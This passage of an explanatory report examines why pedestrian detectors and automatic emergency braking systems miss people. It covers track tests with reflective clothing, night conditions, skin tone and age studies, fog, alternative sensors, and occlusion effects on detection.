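Across all 167 runs, the CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of its runs, the CX-5 in 88% and the Forester in 2% (one collision). These percentages depend on the mix of conditions. Half of the low-beam conditions used reflective clothing, so 84% is not an estimate of how often a CR-V would hit a real pedestrian at night. Each figure in the table also rests on at most six runs, because Kidd and Spivey made up to three runs in each direction and stopped early once a pattern was clear. They did no significance tests. The CR-V's drop from 95% to 62% for white clothes under brighter lighting could easily be chance, but it is much harder to explain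 the unbroken row of zeros for the strips by chance.

The Forester had earned the top rating, "superior", in the standard night test that IIHS used before 2024, and the CR-V had earned the next one, "advanced". The dummy in that test wears a black shirt and blue trousers. When the dummy wore reflective strips, the Forester stopped but the CR-V did not brake at all. Kidd and Spivey suggest that standard dummies may encourage manufacturers to design systems too narrowly around them. According to road.cc, Honda called the clothing test "non-standard" and promised to analyse the results, while Mazda said its engineers were already using them.

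### Complete workwear

The strips in the IIHS test formed a pattern similar to the one on road workers' clothing. But road workers usually wear bright orange or yellow rather than black, and the brighter fabric might restore the outline that black fabric loses. AAA, the American motoring association, tested such clothing in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). It dressed an adult dummy in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material that met the highest US visibility standard for such clothing, and tested four cars at 40 km/h by day and by night. The night runs used low beams and no street lighting. The table shows how many collisions each car avoided in five runs.

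| Car | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, workwear | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, workwear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

At night, workwear had opposite effects on different cars. The Accord braked in three of its five runs with the dummy in ordinary clothes, but neither warned nor braked when the dummy wore workwear. The Malibu began warning at about 14 metres on average for workwear, compared with 11 metres for ordinary clothes. These differences don't show in the combined results, in which the cars avoided 12 of 20 night collisions with the dummy in ordinary clothes and 13 of 20 with it in workwear.

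With only five runs per condition, chance alone would put all three of the Accord's braking runs in the ordinary-clothes group about one time in twelve, even if clothing made no difference. The CR-V, also a Honda, never slowed for either reflective outfit, which makes the Accord's result more convincing.

### Vests, workwear and schoolchildren

ADAC, the German motoring club, published a night test of six cars in October 2026. *ADAC-Studie* (2026) lists them as the Mercedes CLA, Tesla Model Y, BYD Seal, Hyundai Tucson, Dacia Duster and Opel Astra. The testers first drove each car at various speeds toward adult and child dummies without reflective clothing. In each scenario, the highest speed at which a car could still avoid a collision became its reference speed for the other outfits.

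All six cars avoided an adult dummy in an ordinary high-visibility vest. When the dummy wore the standard reflective workwear of police officers, paramedics and construction workers, nearly all of the cars failed to detect it or detected it far too late. All six detected a child in dark clothing, but all except the Mercedes failed when the child wore reflective clothing and a school bag. In that test, the child ran into the road from behind a parked car. The Mercedes also had trouble with the adult in workwear, warning late or braking only partly, according to Heute's *Notbremssysteme erkennen Kinder mit Warnwesten nicht*.

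At the reference speed, the highest at which a car can still avoid the dummy, it has almost no distance to spare, so even a slight delay in detection can cause a collision. At 40 km/h, a car that detects the dummy 0.2 seconds later travels another 2.2 metres before it reacts, while the Tesla in AAA's night test avoided the ordinarily dressed dummy by less than half a metre. Some of the cars that failed ADAC's test might therefore have stopped for the same outfit at a lower speed. The six cars also can't be ranked against each other, because they drove at different speeds.

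In the child test, the school bag changed the small body's outline and the reflective clothing changed its brightness, so the result can't be attributed to the reflectors alone. In dpa-AFX's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*, an ADAC spokesman said the results apply only to the cars tested, though he suspected that other models with the same systems would have similar problems.

ADAC still advises people to wear reflective clothing because it considers the benefit of being visible to drivers much greater than the added risk that an emergency braking system will fail to react.

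### What goes wrong

None of the three organisations examined the software inside the cars, so the cause has to be inferred from which outfits the cars failed on.

One possible explanation is that reflective clothing overexposes the camera image. Retroreflective material sends headlight beams back towards the car, and the camera is close enough to the headlights to receive much of that light. Pixels that reach their maximum value lose all detail, and if the camera shortens its exposure to compensate, the rest of the person becomes darker. However, glare does not seem to explain every result. A larger reflective area should generally do more harm, but the CX-5 slowed by more than half for the fully reflective jacket and not at all for the narrow strips. The reflective vest in ADAC's test also caused no trouble. Glare remains plausible for the CR-V, which did not respond to either the jacket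 or the strips.

A broken outline fits the CX-5's results better. The jacket forms one bright, roughly torso-shaped area, while the strips form separate bars on a body that is nearly invisible against a dark road. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have registered the strips as a "segmented form" rather than a complete human figure. ADAC likewise suspects the software that classifies road users more than the sensors. Auto.cz's *Reflexní oblečení má chodce chránit. Některé automobily kvůli němu ale nezabrzdí* points out that the six cars included both camera-only systems and systems with a camera and radar. A fault in one type of sensor is therefore unlikely to explain all the failures. Two of the three cars in the IIHS test also had both radar and cameras, so at least one of the two that ignored the strips had radar.

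ADAC's experts suspect that reflective strips close to the ground confuse the systems. An ordinary vest has no low strips, while work trousers and children's reflective clothing often do. In the IIHS test, the strips reached the legs and the jacket didn't, but the strips were also on the arms, so the test can't separate the effect of height from that of pattern. Testing a dummy with the same strips only above the waist, then only below the knee, would settle the question. The Camry and the Model 3 avoided every night collision with AAA's dummy in reflective workwear, so low strips don't make every system fail.

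Any of these failures could occur because overexposed figures or broken outlines are rare in the detector's training images. This is an inference, since the manufacturers' training data is not public. In AAA's daytime tests, workwear did not impair detection, even by the Accord, so the fluorescent colours and the cut of the clothes can't be the problem by themselves. If rarity is the cause, the training data probably contains too few images of reflective clothing in headlights at night, and thousands of daytime pictures of road workers might do little to help.

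A car can detect a person and still not brake. After the detector finds an object, other software tracks it over several frames, predicts its path and decides whether a collision is close enough to justify braking. In AAA's daytime runs with ordinary clothes, the Tesla warned of the pedestrian every time but never applied its automatic brakes. It avoided three of the five collisions only because the test driver released the accelerator after the warning, which slows an electric car. In one night run with workwear, the Malibu warned at nearly 16 metres, braked at 6.5 metres and still hit the dummy at 33 km/h. Both systems had detected something. The Accord did not respond at all to the same workwear, which looks much more like a miss, or at least a detection that never became certain enough to use.

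The dummies also add some uncertainty. Their makers design them to look like a person to cameras and radar, but a dummy on a moving platform doesn't swing its strips exactly as a walking person would, and how much this matters is unknown.

### Training on rarer clothes

The most direct remedy is to train on a wider range of clothing. Hasan and colleagues' results with CrowdHuman suggest that variety can help, but CrowdHuman's web photographs differ from Caltech's street video in more than clothing, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from clothing.

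Developers can also edit existing images. They replace the clothes on a labelled pedestrian, or render an artificial person in reflective workwear, and keep the box and the label "person". The invented detector shows what one such image does. The person in the cape scores 0.40 where the correct answer is 1, so the training rule raises every weight in proportion to 0.60 times its feature. A single large step (with the proportionality constant set to 1) has these effects:

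| Object | Outline, legs, head | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in ordinary clothes | 1, 1, 1 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Person in the cape | 0.4, 0.2, 1 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Round sign that resembles a head | 0, 0, 1 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

The detector now finds the person in the cape, but the round sign nearly causes a false alarm. Training therefore also needs more background images, so that the network learns to distinguish unusual people from objects that share some of their features. Edited images have to be realistic too, because reflective strips painted in pale grey by an editing program would not teach a network what real strips look like in a headlight beam.

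Contrastive training uses the same pairs of images differently. It shows the network one person in two outfits and penalises it if its internal features for the two differ much. It also penalises features that are too similar for a person and a piece of background. This encourages the network to rely on whatever stays the same when the clothes change. The network can only learn to ignore changes that the pairs contain, so this method also requires someone to think of including unusual clothing, such as reflective trousers.

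The track tests don't measure the benefit of either method, because none compared a car before and after retraining. They do show that the problem can be solved on existing hardware for at least some outfits, since the Forester stopped for the strips in all but one run and the Mercedes stopped for the child in reflective clothing. ADAC believes software updates could correct many of the failures it found, including in cars already on the road. Updates could correct faults in classification, but they can recover little from an overexposed camera image.

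### Detecting the fabric itself

HitoMi-Cam, a prototype from Fujifilm researcher Ono, detects people by how their clothing material reflects light rather than by their shape. Cotton, polyester and wool, which make up about 80% of the world textile market, reflect daylight in characteristic proportions at different wavelengths. A shirt can therefore reflect light differently from a painted wall of the same visible colour.

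The camera has four lenses with filters centred on 457, 565, 645 and 735 nanometres, from blue to the edge of the near infrared, so each pixel has four brightness values. A neural network with two hidden layers of 16 and 8 units uses these values to classify the pixel as clothing or something else, without considering its neighbours. Software then removes isolated pixels, joins the rest into regions and draws a box around each one. The network has fewer than 700 weights, so a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, can process 23 small images a second.

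In the simulated search-and-rescue scene where the best convolutional detector had an AP of 53.8%, HitoMi-Cam reached 93.5%, with few false alarms, but that result concerns people in unusual postures. Clothing was tested in a simpler outdoor trial, where the prototype detected 71 of 84 kinds of garment (84.5%). It missed the other 13 even though its network had been trained on measured spectra from all 84 kinds. The trial therefore doesn't show how well the method handles fabric it has never encountered.

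Ono presents the method as a complement to ordinary detectors, but using it in a car would raise several difficulties. It detects clothing rather than people, so a jacket on a fence would probably trigger it too. The four lenses record their images at slightly different times and positions. Ono considered these differences negligible in the experiments but a potential problem with faster movement. Ono also photographed a white plate before each scene to correct for the colour of the light, but a moving car can pass from sun to shade to street lighting within seconds. The greatest obstacle is night, when the failures in the track tests occurred, because the method assumes the spectrum of daylight and white LED headlights emit very little light at 735 nanometres.

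## Why are people and vehicles in dark areas missed?

Detectors miss people and vehicles in dark areas mainly because the camera records too little light from them, or because the training data contains too few night images for the detector to recognise what the camera does record. More training data can correct only the second problem. The first requires better lighting, a better camera or another kind of sensor.

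### What darkness does to an image

Each pixel in a camera counts photons during a short exposure. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects N of them on average varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. The variation is about 100 photons, or 1% of the signal, when the pixel collects 10,000, but about 10 photons, or 10%, when it collects 100. The camera's electronics also add noise, which hardly matters by day but can obscure a very weak signal.

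A person stands out if the difference in brightness between them and the background is large compared with this noise. The contrast-to-noise ratio (CNR) measures this:

CNR = difference in brightness / noise

In this invented example, a camera has brightness levels from 0 to 255 and a constant noise of 3 levels, although real noise varies with brightness. By day, a person at level 120 on a road at level 90 has a CNR of 30 / 3 = 10 in each pixel. At night, the same person might be at level 12 and the road at level 10, which gives a CNR of 2 / 3 = 0.67. A pixel on the person is then brighter than a pixel on the road only about two times in three. Brightening the image afterwards doesn't help, because multiplying every value by ten puts the person at 120 and the road at 100 but also raises the noise to 30.

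Averaging helps because the average of n pixels has only 1/√n as much noise, provided that the noise in each pixel is independent. If the person covers 1,600 pixels, averaging them all raises the CNR from 0.67 to about 27, so this area is clearly brighter than the road. The person's shape is much harder to recover. To find the edge of a leg or the gap between two legs, the detector has to compare small groups of pixels, and a 3 by 3 patch has a CNR of only 2. Averaging over larger patches would blur the gap away. The detector can therefore have strong evidence that something is there but little evidence that it is a person rather than a rubbish bag or a dry patch on a wet road.

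A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves. With the Caltech camera, a person 20 metres away is about 90 pixels tall. At that distance, someone crossing the road at 1.5 metres per second would move 2.5 pixels during a 1/30-second exposure, and their swinging legs would move farther.

When a camera exposes for a sunlit road or a street lamp, it records deep shadows with only a few brightness levels, so people in shadow can be hard to detect even at midday. Storing the image in a smaller format can make this worse. The EuroCity Persons camera recorded 16-bit images with 65,536 levels, which Braun and colleagues converted to 8-bit images with 256. They used a logarithmic curve, which reserves more levels for dark areas. Dividing the range evenly would put a person at level 1,200 and a road at 1,050 both at level 4, while a simple logarithmic curve would put the person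 at 163 and the road at 160. Their night images still have low contrast, faded colours and motion blur, despite separate settings for day and night.

### Too little light or too few night images

No detector can find a person in a dark street if the pixel values would be the same without them. Usually the person changes at least some pixel values, and a detector can use that difference if it was trained on similar images.

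To test how much the training images matter, Braun and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on night images, on day images and on a mixture, with the same number of training samples each time. The table shows MR^-2, in per cent, on the dataset's own Reasonable subset.

| Training images | Miss rate by day | Miss rate at night |
|---|---|---|
| Day only | 14.5 | 33.4 |
| Night only | 21.3 | 18.6 |
| Mixture | 14.6 | 23.1 |

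The detector trained on day images does 18.9 points worse at night than by day. Training on night images removes 14.8 of those points, or almost four-fifths. The remaining 4.1 points are a rough estimate of how much the poorer quality of night images lowers performance.

That estimate is probably too low for the darkest roads. EuroCity Persons shows city streets, many with street lamps, and annotators could label only the people they could see. Someone completely hidden by the dark has no true box, so the benchmark doesn't count them as missed.

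Training on both day and night images hardly affected the daytime result, so a developer can add night images without losing much daytime performance. EuroCity Persons has 7,118 night images and 40,217 day images. In daytime tests, Braun and colleagues found that performance kept improving with the logarithm of the number of training images, so each doubling brought a similar gain. More night images would probably help in the same way.

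Too much light can also cause detectors to miss people at night. The detector found fewer of the pedestrians within 8 metres of the car, perhaps because the headlights created very bright spots on their lower bodies.

The evidence on vehicles is less direct. Headlights and tail lights make a moving car conspicuous, but an unlit parked car may be visible only as reflectors and a dark outline. In the clear-day training experiments described earlier, detectors also did much worse on cars on rainy nights, but darkness, rain and unfamiliar images could all have contributed to that drop. Averaged over all road users, the Faster R-CNN with GIFT scored more than three times as high on those nights as the older version. Both processed the same images, so lost light can't explain most of the older detector's poor result.

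### Automatic braking on lit and unlit roads

Crash records show a similar weakness in cars on the road. Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, compared cars of the same model with and without pedestrian AEB, which was optional on the models she studied. One method compared pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year, and the other compared pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the system can't affect.

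To illustrate the second comparison, suppose that cars without AEB have 100 pedestrian crashes for every 1,000 times another vehicle hits them from behind, and cars with AEB have 73. AEB then seems to prevent 27% of pedestrian crashes. The comparison doesn't require mileage records because the rear impacts indicate how much each group drives in traffic.

IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) describes a study of nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes involving cars from model years 2017 to 2020. Pedestrian AEB was associated with a 27% lower rate of pedestrian crashes overall. In the nearly 650 crash records that included lighting details, the system reduced the odds of a pedestrian crash by 32% in daylight and by 33% under artificial lighting at dawn, dusk or night, but made no difference on unlit roads at night.

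The result for unlit roads is less certain than the overall figure because it is based on only some of the 650 crashes, and the study could have missed a small benefit. Speed may also partly explain the result, since unlit roads often have higher limits and Cicchino found no benefit at limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more. Still, the similar results for daylight and lit roads suggest that ordinary street lighting is often enough for these systems. High beams can also help. In the IIHS clothing test, they raised the CR-V's average speed reduction for a dummy in black on the unlit track from 0% to 40%.

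In January 2025, IIHS repeated the 27% estimate and again called the effect on dark roads negligible. Newer cars may do better, because IIHS has tested pedestrian AEB at night since 2022 and manufacturers have an incentive to improve their ratings. But IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that only 4 of the first 23 vehicles tested earned the top rating, while more than half earned the lowest rating or no credit. According to IIHS's *Regulators should require pedestrian AEB that works in the dark* (2022), more than a third of fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night on unlit roads.

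### Skin tone, age and lighting

Only measurement can show whether skin tone affects miss rates. Dark skin reflects less light than pale skin, so it might make a person harder to detect against a dark background, but a pale face can blend into a pale wall, and clothes cover most of a pedestrian's body.

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) tested how well eight variants of Faster R-CNN and the closely related Mask R-CNN detected people with lighter and darker skin in BDD100K, a set of American driving images. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, which is usually used to define a miss, the average AP was 92.0 for lighter-skinned people and 91.4 for darker-skinned people. At the stricter threshold of 0.75, it was 67.1 and 55.9. The detectors therefore found both groups almost equally well but drew less accurate boxes around people with darker skin.

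Even the gap in box accuracy is uncertain, because the test included only 100 darker-skinned people. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the AP for a group of that size could be off by 17 points. All eight detectors showed the gap, but they were tested on the same 100 people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In a separate test of one detector on night images, AP was higher for darker-skinned people, but there were only 15 of them. Wilson and colleagues found no evidence that the time of day caused the overall gap.

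The best-known claim about skin tone comes from *Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), later retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The study tested eight detectors on images from CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100K. The first version reported that the miss rate was 7.5 percentage points higher for darker-skinned pedestrians than for lighter-skinned ones. In the latest version, the difference is 0.44 points.

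Nearly all of the original difference came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, with gaps of 31 and 28 points. The other six had an average gap of about 0.2 points. YOLOX and RetinaNet also had exactly the same miss rate for darker-skinned people, 38.78%. That is an odd coincidence for two different designs and may be due to a data-processing error. The latest version no longer has the large gaps. On images of medium contrast, for example, YOLOX misses 5.8% of lighter-skinned people and 3.4% of darker-skinned people.

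By then, the original figure had already spread. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) reported "major age and race biases". In GovTech's *Are driverless cars less effective at spotting kids and people of color?*, co-author Jie Zhang argued that commercial systems almost certainly have the same problem, because manufacturers usually build on the same open-source software. That doesn't follow, because a manufacturer can train the same software on different images, and many cars also use radar. The later correction also removes most of the evidence for a skin-tone gap in the research detectors.

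The result for children has held up better. In the latest version, the detectors' miss rate is 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults, and every version shows a large gap. Li and colleagues attribute it mainly to size, since children fill fewer pixels. The gap remained when they reduced the number of adults in the test to as little as a fifth of the original number. This rules out an effect of the unequal test groups, but not a shortage of children in the training images.

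It is unclear whether darkness widens the age gap. Li and colleagues report that the gap grows from 22.5 points by day to 25.5 at night. But the night part of EuroCity Persons, which supplied most of the night images, contains only 68 labelled children. With so few, a miss rate of around 65% has a standard error of about 6 points, so the 3-point increase could easily be due to chance.

The choice of detector matters far more than any of these changes. On night images, the best of the eight detectors missed 7% of adults and the worst missed 73%. Lost light can't explain that difference, because all eight received the same images. Some of it may come from different thresholds, since Li and colleagues didn't count false alarms.

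*Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) darkened photographs to separate the effect of lighting from that of the rest of the scene. A detector from the DETR family did worse on people of every skin tone as the images got darker, and it did somewhat better overall on people with lighter skin. With 1,000 images for each skin tone, the results varied more, so the size of the difference remains uncertain.

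### Fog and rain

Fog reduces contrast even when there is plenty of light. Its droplets scatter light from the person out of the camera's view and scatter other light into it, so the person and the background both approach the colour of the fog. A simple model of the remaining contrast is

contrast at distance d = original contrast × e^(−3d / V)

where V is the visibility, the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left. With a visibility of 50 metres, a person 30 metres away keeps about 17% of their original contrast. The daytime difference of 30 levels in the earlier example shrinks to 5, and the CNR falls from 10 to 1.7.

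In 2026, ADAC tested emergency braking in poor visibility, using a hall that can produce fog, heavy rain and a low, dazzling sun. *ADAC Tests Emergency Braking Assist Systems in Rain and Fog*, from 4activeSystems, which supplied the dummies, describes the set-up. Each car drove at 30 km/h towards either an adult dummy crossing its path or a stationary dummy car with brake lights. In dense fog, many of the cars failed to detect the pedestrian or the vehicle reliably.

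The Hungarian news site Origo reports results for individual cars. The camera-only Tesla recognised the pedestrian in all conditions but several times did not react. The Mercedes CLA performed best and detected the pedestrian reliably even in dense fog, but in one run it started to brake, then released the brakes and hit the dummy. Better image contrast might not have prevented these failures, because both cars had already detected the pedestrian. The BYD's system hardly worked in rain or fog and didn't warn the driver that poor visibility was affecting it.

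### What other sensors see at night

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects emit because of their temperature, so they need no lighting. A person with a skin temperature of 30°C stands out from a road at 10°C. The contrast is weaker when the evening is hot and the asphalt may be as warm as the skin, or when a thick coat keeps the person's outer surface close to the air temperature. A recently driven car has a warm engine and tyres, but one that has been parked for hours may be hard to distinguish from its surroundings.

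LiDAR supplies its own light, so it can record a rough three-dimensional shape even in the dark. But black fabric reflects less of each laser pulse, and fog scatters the pulses. In ADAC's test, a Nio with LiDAR did poorly in dense fog.

Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog much better than light does. It measures distance and speed well but gives only a coarse outline, and a human body reflects radio waves more weakly than a metal car does. Radar can therefore show that something is moving ahead on a dark road when a camera can't, but it is less useful for telling whether it is a person.

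IIHS compared some of these sensors in a track test of eight small SUVs, first with high beams and then low beams. The Volkswagen Taos, which used only radar, did about as well in complete darkness as in daylight, but it had the worst daytime result. The other cars generally did worse in the dark. On IIHS's daytime scale, the decline was typically enough to take a car from the top rating to the middle one with high beams, and to the lowest with low beams.

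Neither sensor type nor headlight quality explained why some cars did better than others at night. The two best, the Toyota C-HR and the Ford Bronco Sport, combined a camera with radar, but three other cars with the same combination did no better than the two that had only cameras. The two worst cars on low beams had headlights with IIHS's top rating, while the C-HR did best on low beams even when IIHS tested it with poor headlights.

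## Why are partly hidden people and vehicles missed?

When a parked van hides part of a pedestrian, the image shows van where the rest of the body would be. The detector has to recognise the person from the visible part and estimate where the rest of the body is, often after training on few similar examples. In a crowd, non-maximum suppression (NMS) may then delete a correct box because it overlaps someone else's. On CityPersons and Caltech, Cascade R-CNN's miss rate for heavily hidden pedestrians is three to nine times its miss rate for mostly visible ones.

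### Lost evidence and misleading evidence

The invented detector from the clothing example combines evidence from a person's outline, legs and head. If a low hedge covers a person's shins, the outline feature might drop to 0.9 and the legs feature to 0.7. The score is then 0.79, still well above the threshold of 0.5, because most of the evidence remains. A parked car that hides the same person from the waist down might lower the outline feature to 0.5 and the legs feature to 0. The score then falls to 0.38, so the detector misses the person even though their head and shoulders are visible.

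The features of the car in front also lower the person's score. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN divides the features inside each proposed region into a small grid, typically 7 by 7 cells, before classifying them. If only the top 40% of the person is visible, about four of the seven rows describe the car. In training, the network has learned to count door panels and wheels as evidence against a person. Giving the invented detector a feature for car parts, with a weight of −1, lowers the score from 0.38 to 0.18. One-stage detectors don't cut out regions, but each cell of their feature map draws on a wide patch of the image, so the car's features still mix with the person's.

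### Guessing the rest of the box

Even if the score is high enough, the detector has to place a box around the whole body, including the hidden part. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 100 pixels tall and 41 wide, and a detector that always draws boxes in those proportions estimates the height at 70 pixels. Its box is only 29 pixels wide. With the top edge and the centre line in the right place, the IoU is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which counts as a miss. A detector that made the same error in height but got the width right would have an IoU of 0.7 and pass.

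Modern detectors usually estimate a partly hidden person's height well. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) compared boxes from YOLOv8x, a one-stage detector, with KITTI's labels. The median predicted height was 99% to 100% of the labelled height, however much of the person was hidden. But 15% of the boxes around largely hidden people were more than 10% too short, compared with 1% around fully visible people. The comparison includes only boxes that matched a person at an IoU of 0.5, so it leaves out the worst estimates, which count as misses.

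### Few hidden people to learn from

Hasan and colleagues argue that driving datasets contain relatively few pedestrians with difficult occlusions, while web photographs show more kinds of occlusion. Developers may reduce the number of these examples further by marking heavily hidden people as "ignore" regions during training. Training then doesn't correct the network when it gives such a person a low score. The effect is worse if annotators overlook the person, because training then treats the person as background and lowers the score.

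Detectors seem to learn best from a mixture of partly hidden and fully visible examples. In *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context*, King, Leeds and colleagues (2025) trained YOLOv3 to recognise grocery items and got better results from such a mixture than from either kind alone. Grocery packets are rigid and vary far less than pedestrians, so this is only weak evidence about street scenes.

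### When NMS deletes a neighbour

A detector can find a partly hidden person, draw the right box and still leave them out of its output. Suppose two people stand one behind the other, each with a true box of 40 by 100 pixels, and the second box is 12 pixels to the right of the first. The boxes share a strip 28 pixels wide:

IoU = 2,800 / (4,000 + 4,000 − 2,800) = 2,800 / 5,200 = 0.54

If two boxes overlap by more than NMS's limit of 0.5, it keeps the one with the higher score, usually the box around the person in front, and deletes the other. When the boxes are 14 pixels apart, their IoU is 0.48 and NMS keeps both. Raising the limit to 0.6 would also keep the hidden person's box when the IoU is between 0.5 and 0.6. But it would keep duplicate boxes on the same person in that range too, and each duplicate is a false alarm.

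Drawing the box around only the visible part doesn't solve the problem. If the front person's body fills the shared strip, the rear person is visible only in a strip 12 pixels wide. A box around that strip doesn't overlap the front person's box, so NMS keeps it. But its IoU with the rear person's full box is only 0.3, so the benchmark still counts the rear person as missed.

NMS can also keep the wrong box. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *DensePed-Lite* that a detector may be confident that a visible head belongs to a person but very unsure where the body's edges are. Standard NMS ranks boxes by class confidence, so it can keep a badly placed box with a high score and delete a better one.

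### Hidden by people or by objects

People and vehicles cause misses in different ways when they hide a pedestrian. If another person is in front, the region still contains arms, legs and clothing, so the detector may give it a high score for "person", but it is hard to tell the two people apart and keep both boxes. If a parked car is in front, the car's features lower the pedestrian's "person" score. The car's box doesn't delete the pedestrian's, because NMS usually compares only boxes of the same class.

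Both situations are common in driving images. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) sorted the labelled people in CityPersons' validation images using labels that show which object each pixel belongs to. Of these people, 438 were hidden mainly by other people, 364 mainly by objects (including those cut off by the edge of the image), and 130 by both. The remaining 1,617 were clearly visible. The researchers report miss rates only for the clearly visible people, so their counts don't show which kind of obstruction causes more misses.

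Missing a lone pedestrian behind a van is probably more dangerous than missing the rear person in a group, because the car may still brake for the person in front.

People in crowds can stay hidden for many frames, which limits how much video helps. *GateTrace* (2026) tested trackers, which link detections from frame to frame, and used them to count people crossing set places in crowd video. Three trackers that shared a detector recorded 206 to 208 of 210 crossings by highly visible people, but only 70 to 84 of 180 by people with low visibility.

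### How the miss rate rises

Hasan and colleagues report that Cascade R-CNN has an MR^-2 of 11.2% on the Reasonable subset of CityPersons and 37.1% on the Heavy subset. On Caltech, the figures are 6.2% and 55.3%. The larger gap on Caltech may be partly due to its repetitive training images, which probably show few kinds of obstruction. CSP does better than Cascade R-CNN on Caltech's Heavy subset, at 46.6%.

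The Reasonable subset combines people who are fully visible with people who are up to 35% hidden. Feifel and colleagues list published CityPersons results that report these two groups separately. The table shows MR^-2 in per cent.

| Detector | Visibility 0.90 to 1 | Visibility 0.65 to 0.90 | Visibility below 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSP | 7.3 | 10.4 | 49.3 |
| PRNet | 6.8 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| BGCNet | 6.1 | 8.0 | 43.9 |

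Hiding up to about a third of a person raises the miss rate by only two or three points. When more than that is hidden, the miss rate rises more than fourfold. The invented detector behaves similarly, because its score stays above the threshold when part of the legs is hidden, but not when all of the legs and half the outline are. The last column also includes people who are almost completely hidden, whom we can't expect any camera-based detector to find. When Hasan and colleagues excluded people with a visibility below 0.2, CSP's miss rate was 39.4% rather than 49.3%.

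Heavily hidden people can be close to an automated car. Feifel and colleagues show a scene in which the Reasonable subset leaves out a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car. Most of the clearly visible people in CityPersons are distant, and only 348 of the 1,617 are tall enough in the image to be within about 22 metres, the distance Feifel and colleagues calculate for an emergency stop from 30 km/h.

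It is hard to tell how much detectors have improved on hidden people since 2022, because newer studies often report recall and AP instead of MR^-2 and don't separate people by visibility. The lowest Heavy score in Feifel and colleagues' list is 32.6%, for F2DNet, a pedestrian detector from 2022. In Wang, Liu and colleagues' 2026 comparison on CityPersons, the highest recall was 54.1%, for YOLOv11s. Faster R-CNN, the oldest design in the comparison, reached 51.4%. The misses in that comparison can't all be attributed to occlusion, because the team reduced the images to 640 pixels across, less than a third of their original width, so a pedestrian 50 pixels tall shrank to about 16.

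In the most recent results by occlusion level, Onyenweaku and colleagues found that YOLOv8x missed 3% of fully visible pedestrians in KITTI, 10% of partly hidden ones and 27% of largely hidden ones. These are plain miss rates, so they can't be compared directly with the MR^-2 scores, but they show the same steep rise.

### Which hidden body parts matter most

Visibility counts every part of the body equally, so a hidden head and hidden shins could give the same value, even though a detector might depend on one much more than the other.

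*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 194,909 pedestrians from EuroCity Persons, all more than 60 pixels tall. Annotators had marked 17 points on each body, from ankles to eyes, and recorded whether each was hidden. The eight detectors were ALFNet, CSP, MGAN, F2DNet, Cascade R-CNN and three versions of YOLOv12, a recent one-stage detector. For each body point, the team subtracted the miss rate when the point was visible from the miss rate when it was hidden.

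At a confidence threshold of 0.25, hiding a point on the lower body (hip, knee or ankle) raised the miss rate by 21.1 percentage points on average. The increase was 12.2 points for the arms and shoulders and 4.7 points for the head. The table shows how much these increases varied between detectors.

| Detector | Overall miss rate (%) | Increase, left ankle hidden | Increase, left wrist hidden | Increase, left eye hidden |
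|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.6 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| F2DNet | 11.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| YOLOv12-S | 19.8 | 32.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| YOLOv12-S, further trained on CityPersons | 22.9 | 20.9 | 10.0 | 3.5 |

The order is the same for every detector in the table. Further training on CityPersons reduced YOLOv12-S's dependence on the ankle by more than a third, which suggests that the dependence comes partly from the training images. The study didn't count false alarms, so the overall miss rates are not a fair ranking of the detectors.

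Khoshkdahan and colleagues explain the result by noting that low, wide obstacles such as cars often leave only a person's upper body and head in view. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the value of the legs, because someone with a hidden ankle often has hidden knees and hips too, which means a large part of their body is hidden. An eye, however, counts as hidden whenever the person faces away, even if nothing stands in front of them. About half the people in the dataset have a hidden eye, and the detectors found people facing away more reliably than people facing the camera. To measure how much each body part contributes, researchers would need to cover equal areas of the same people, first at the legs and then at the head.

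Posture and the direction people faced also made a difference. The average miss rate was 6.8 points higher for people with their legs together than for people with their legs apart or a knee bent. It was 4.9 points higher for people with straight elbows than for those with a bent one. People seen from the side had a miss rate 3.0 points higher than people facing the camera and 6.3 points higher than people facing away. These gaps remained when the team tested only people taller than 110 pixels, so small size doesn't explain them.

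Few other objects have the shape of separated legs, but legs held together can look like a post. A pedestrian also looks narrower from the side, and the nearer arm and leg may hide the others. This matters because pedestrians crossing in front of a car usually have their side to it.

Some people seen from the side may count as missed because the detector's box is the wrong width. If a person seen from the side is 100 pixels tall and 20 wide, a box with CityPersons' fixed proportions is 41 pixels wide and has an IoU of only 0.49. The results for YOLOv12-S fit this explanation. Before further training on CityPersons, it missed people seen from the side only 0.4 points more often than people facing the camera, and afterwards 4.0 points more often. The gap for people with their legs together fell instead, from 12.6 to 6.8 points at a threshold of 0.75, so box width is unlikely to be its main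 cause.

### Partly hidden vehicles

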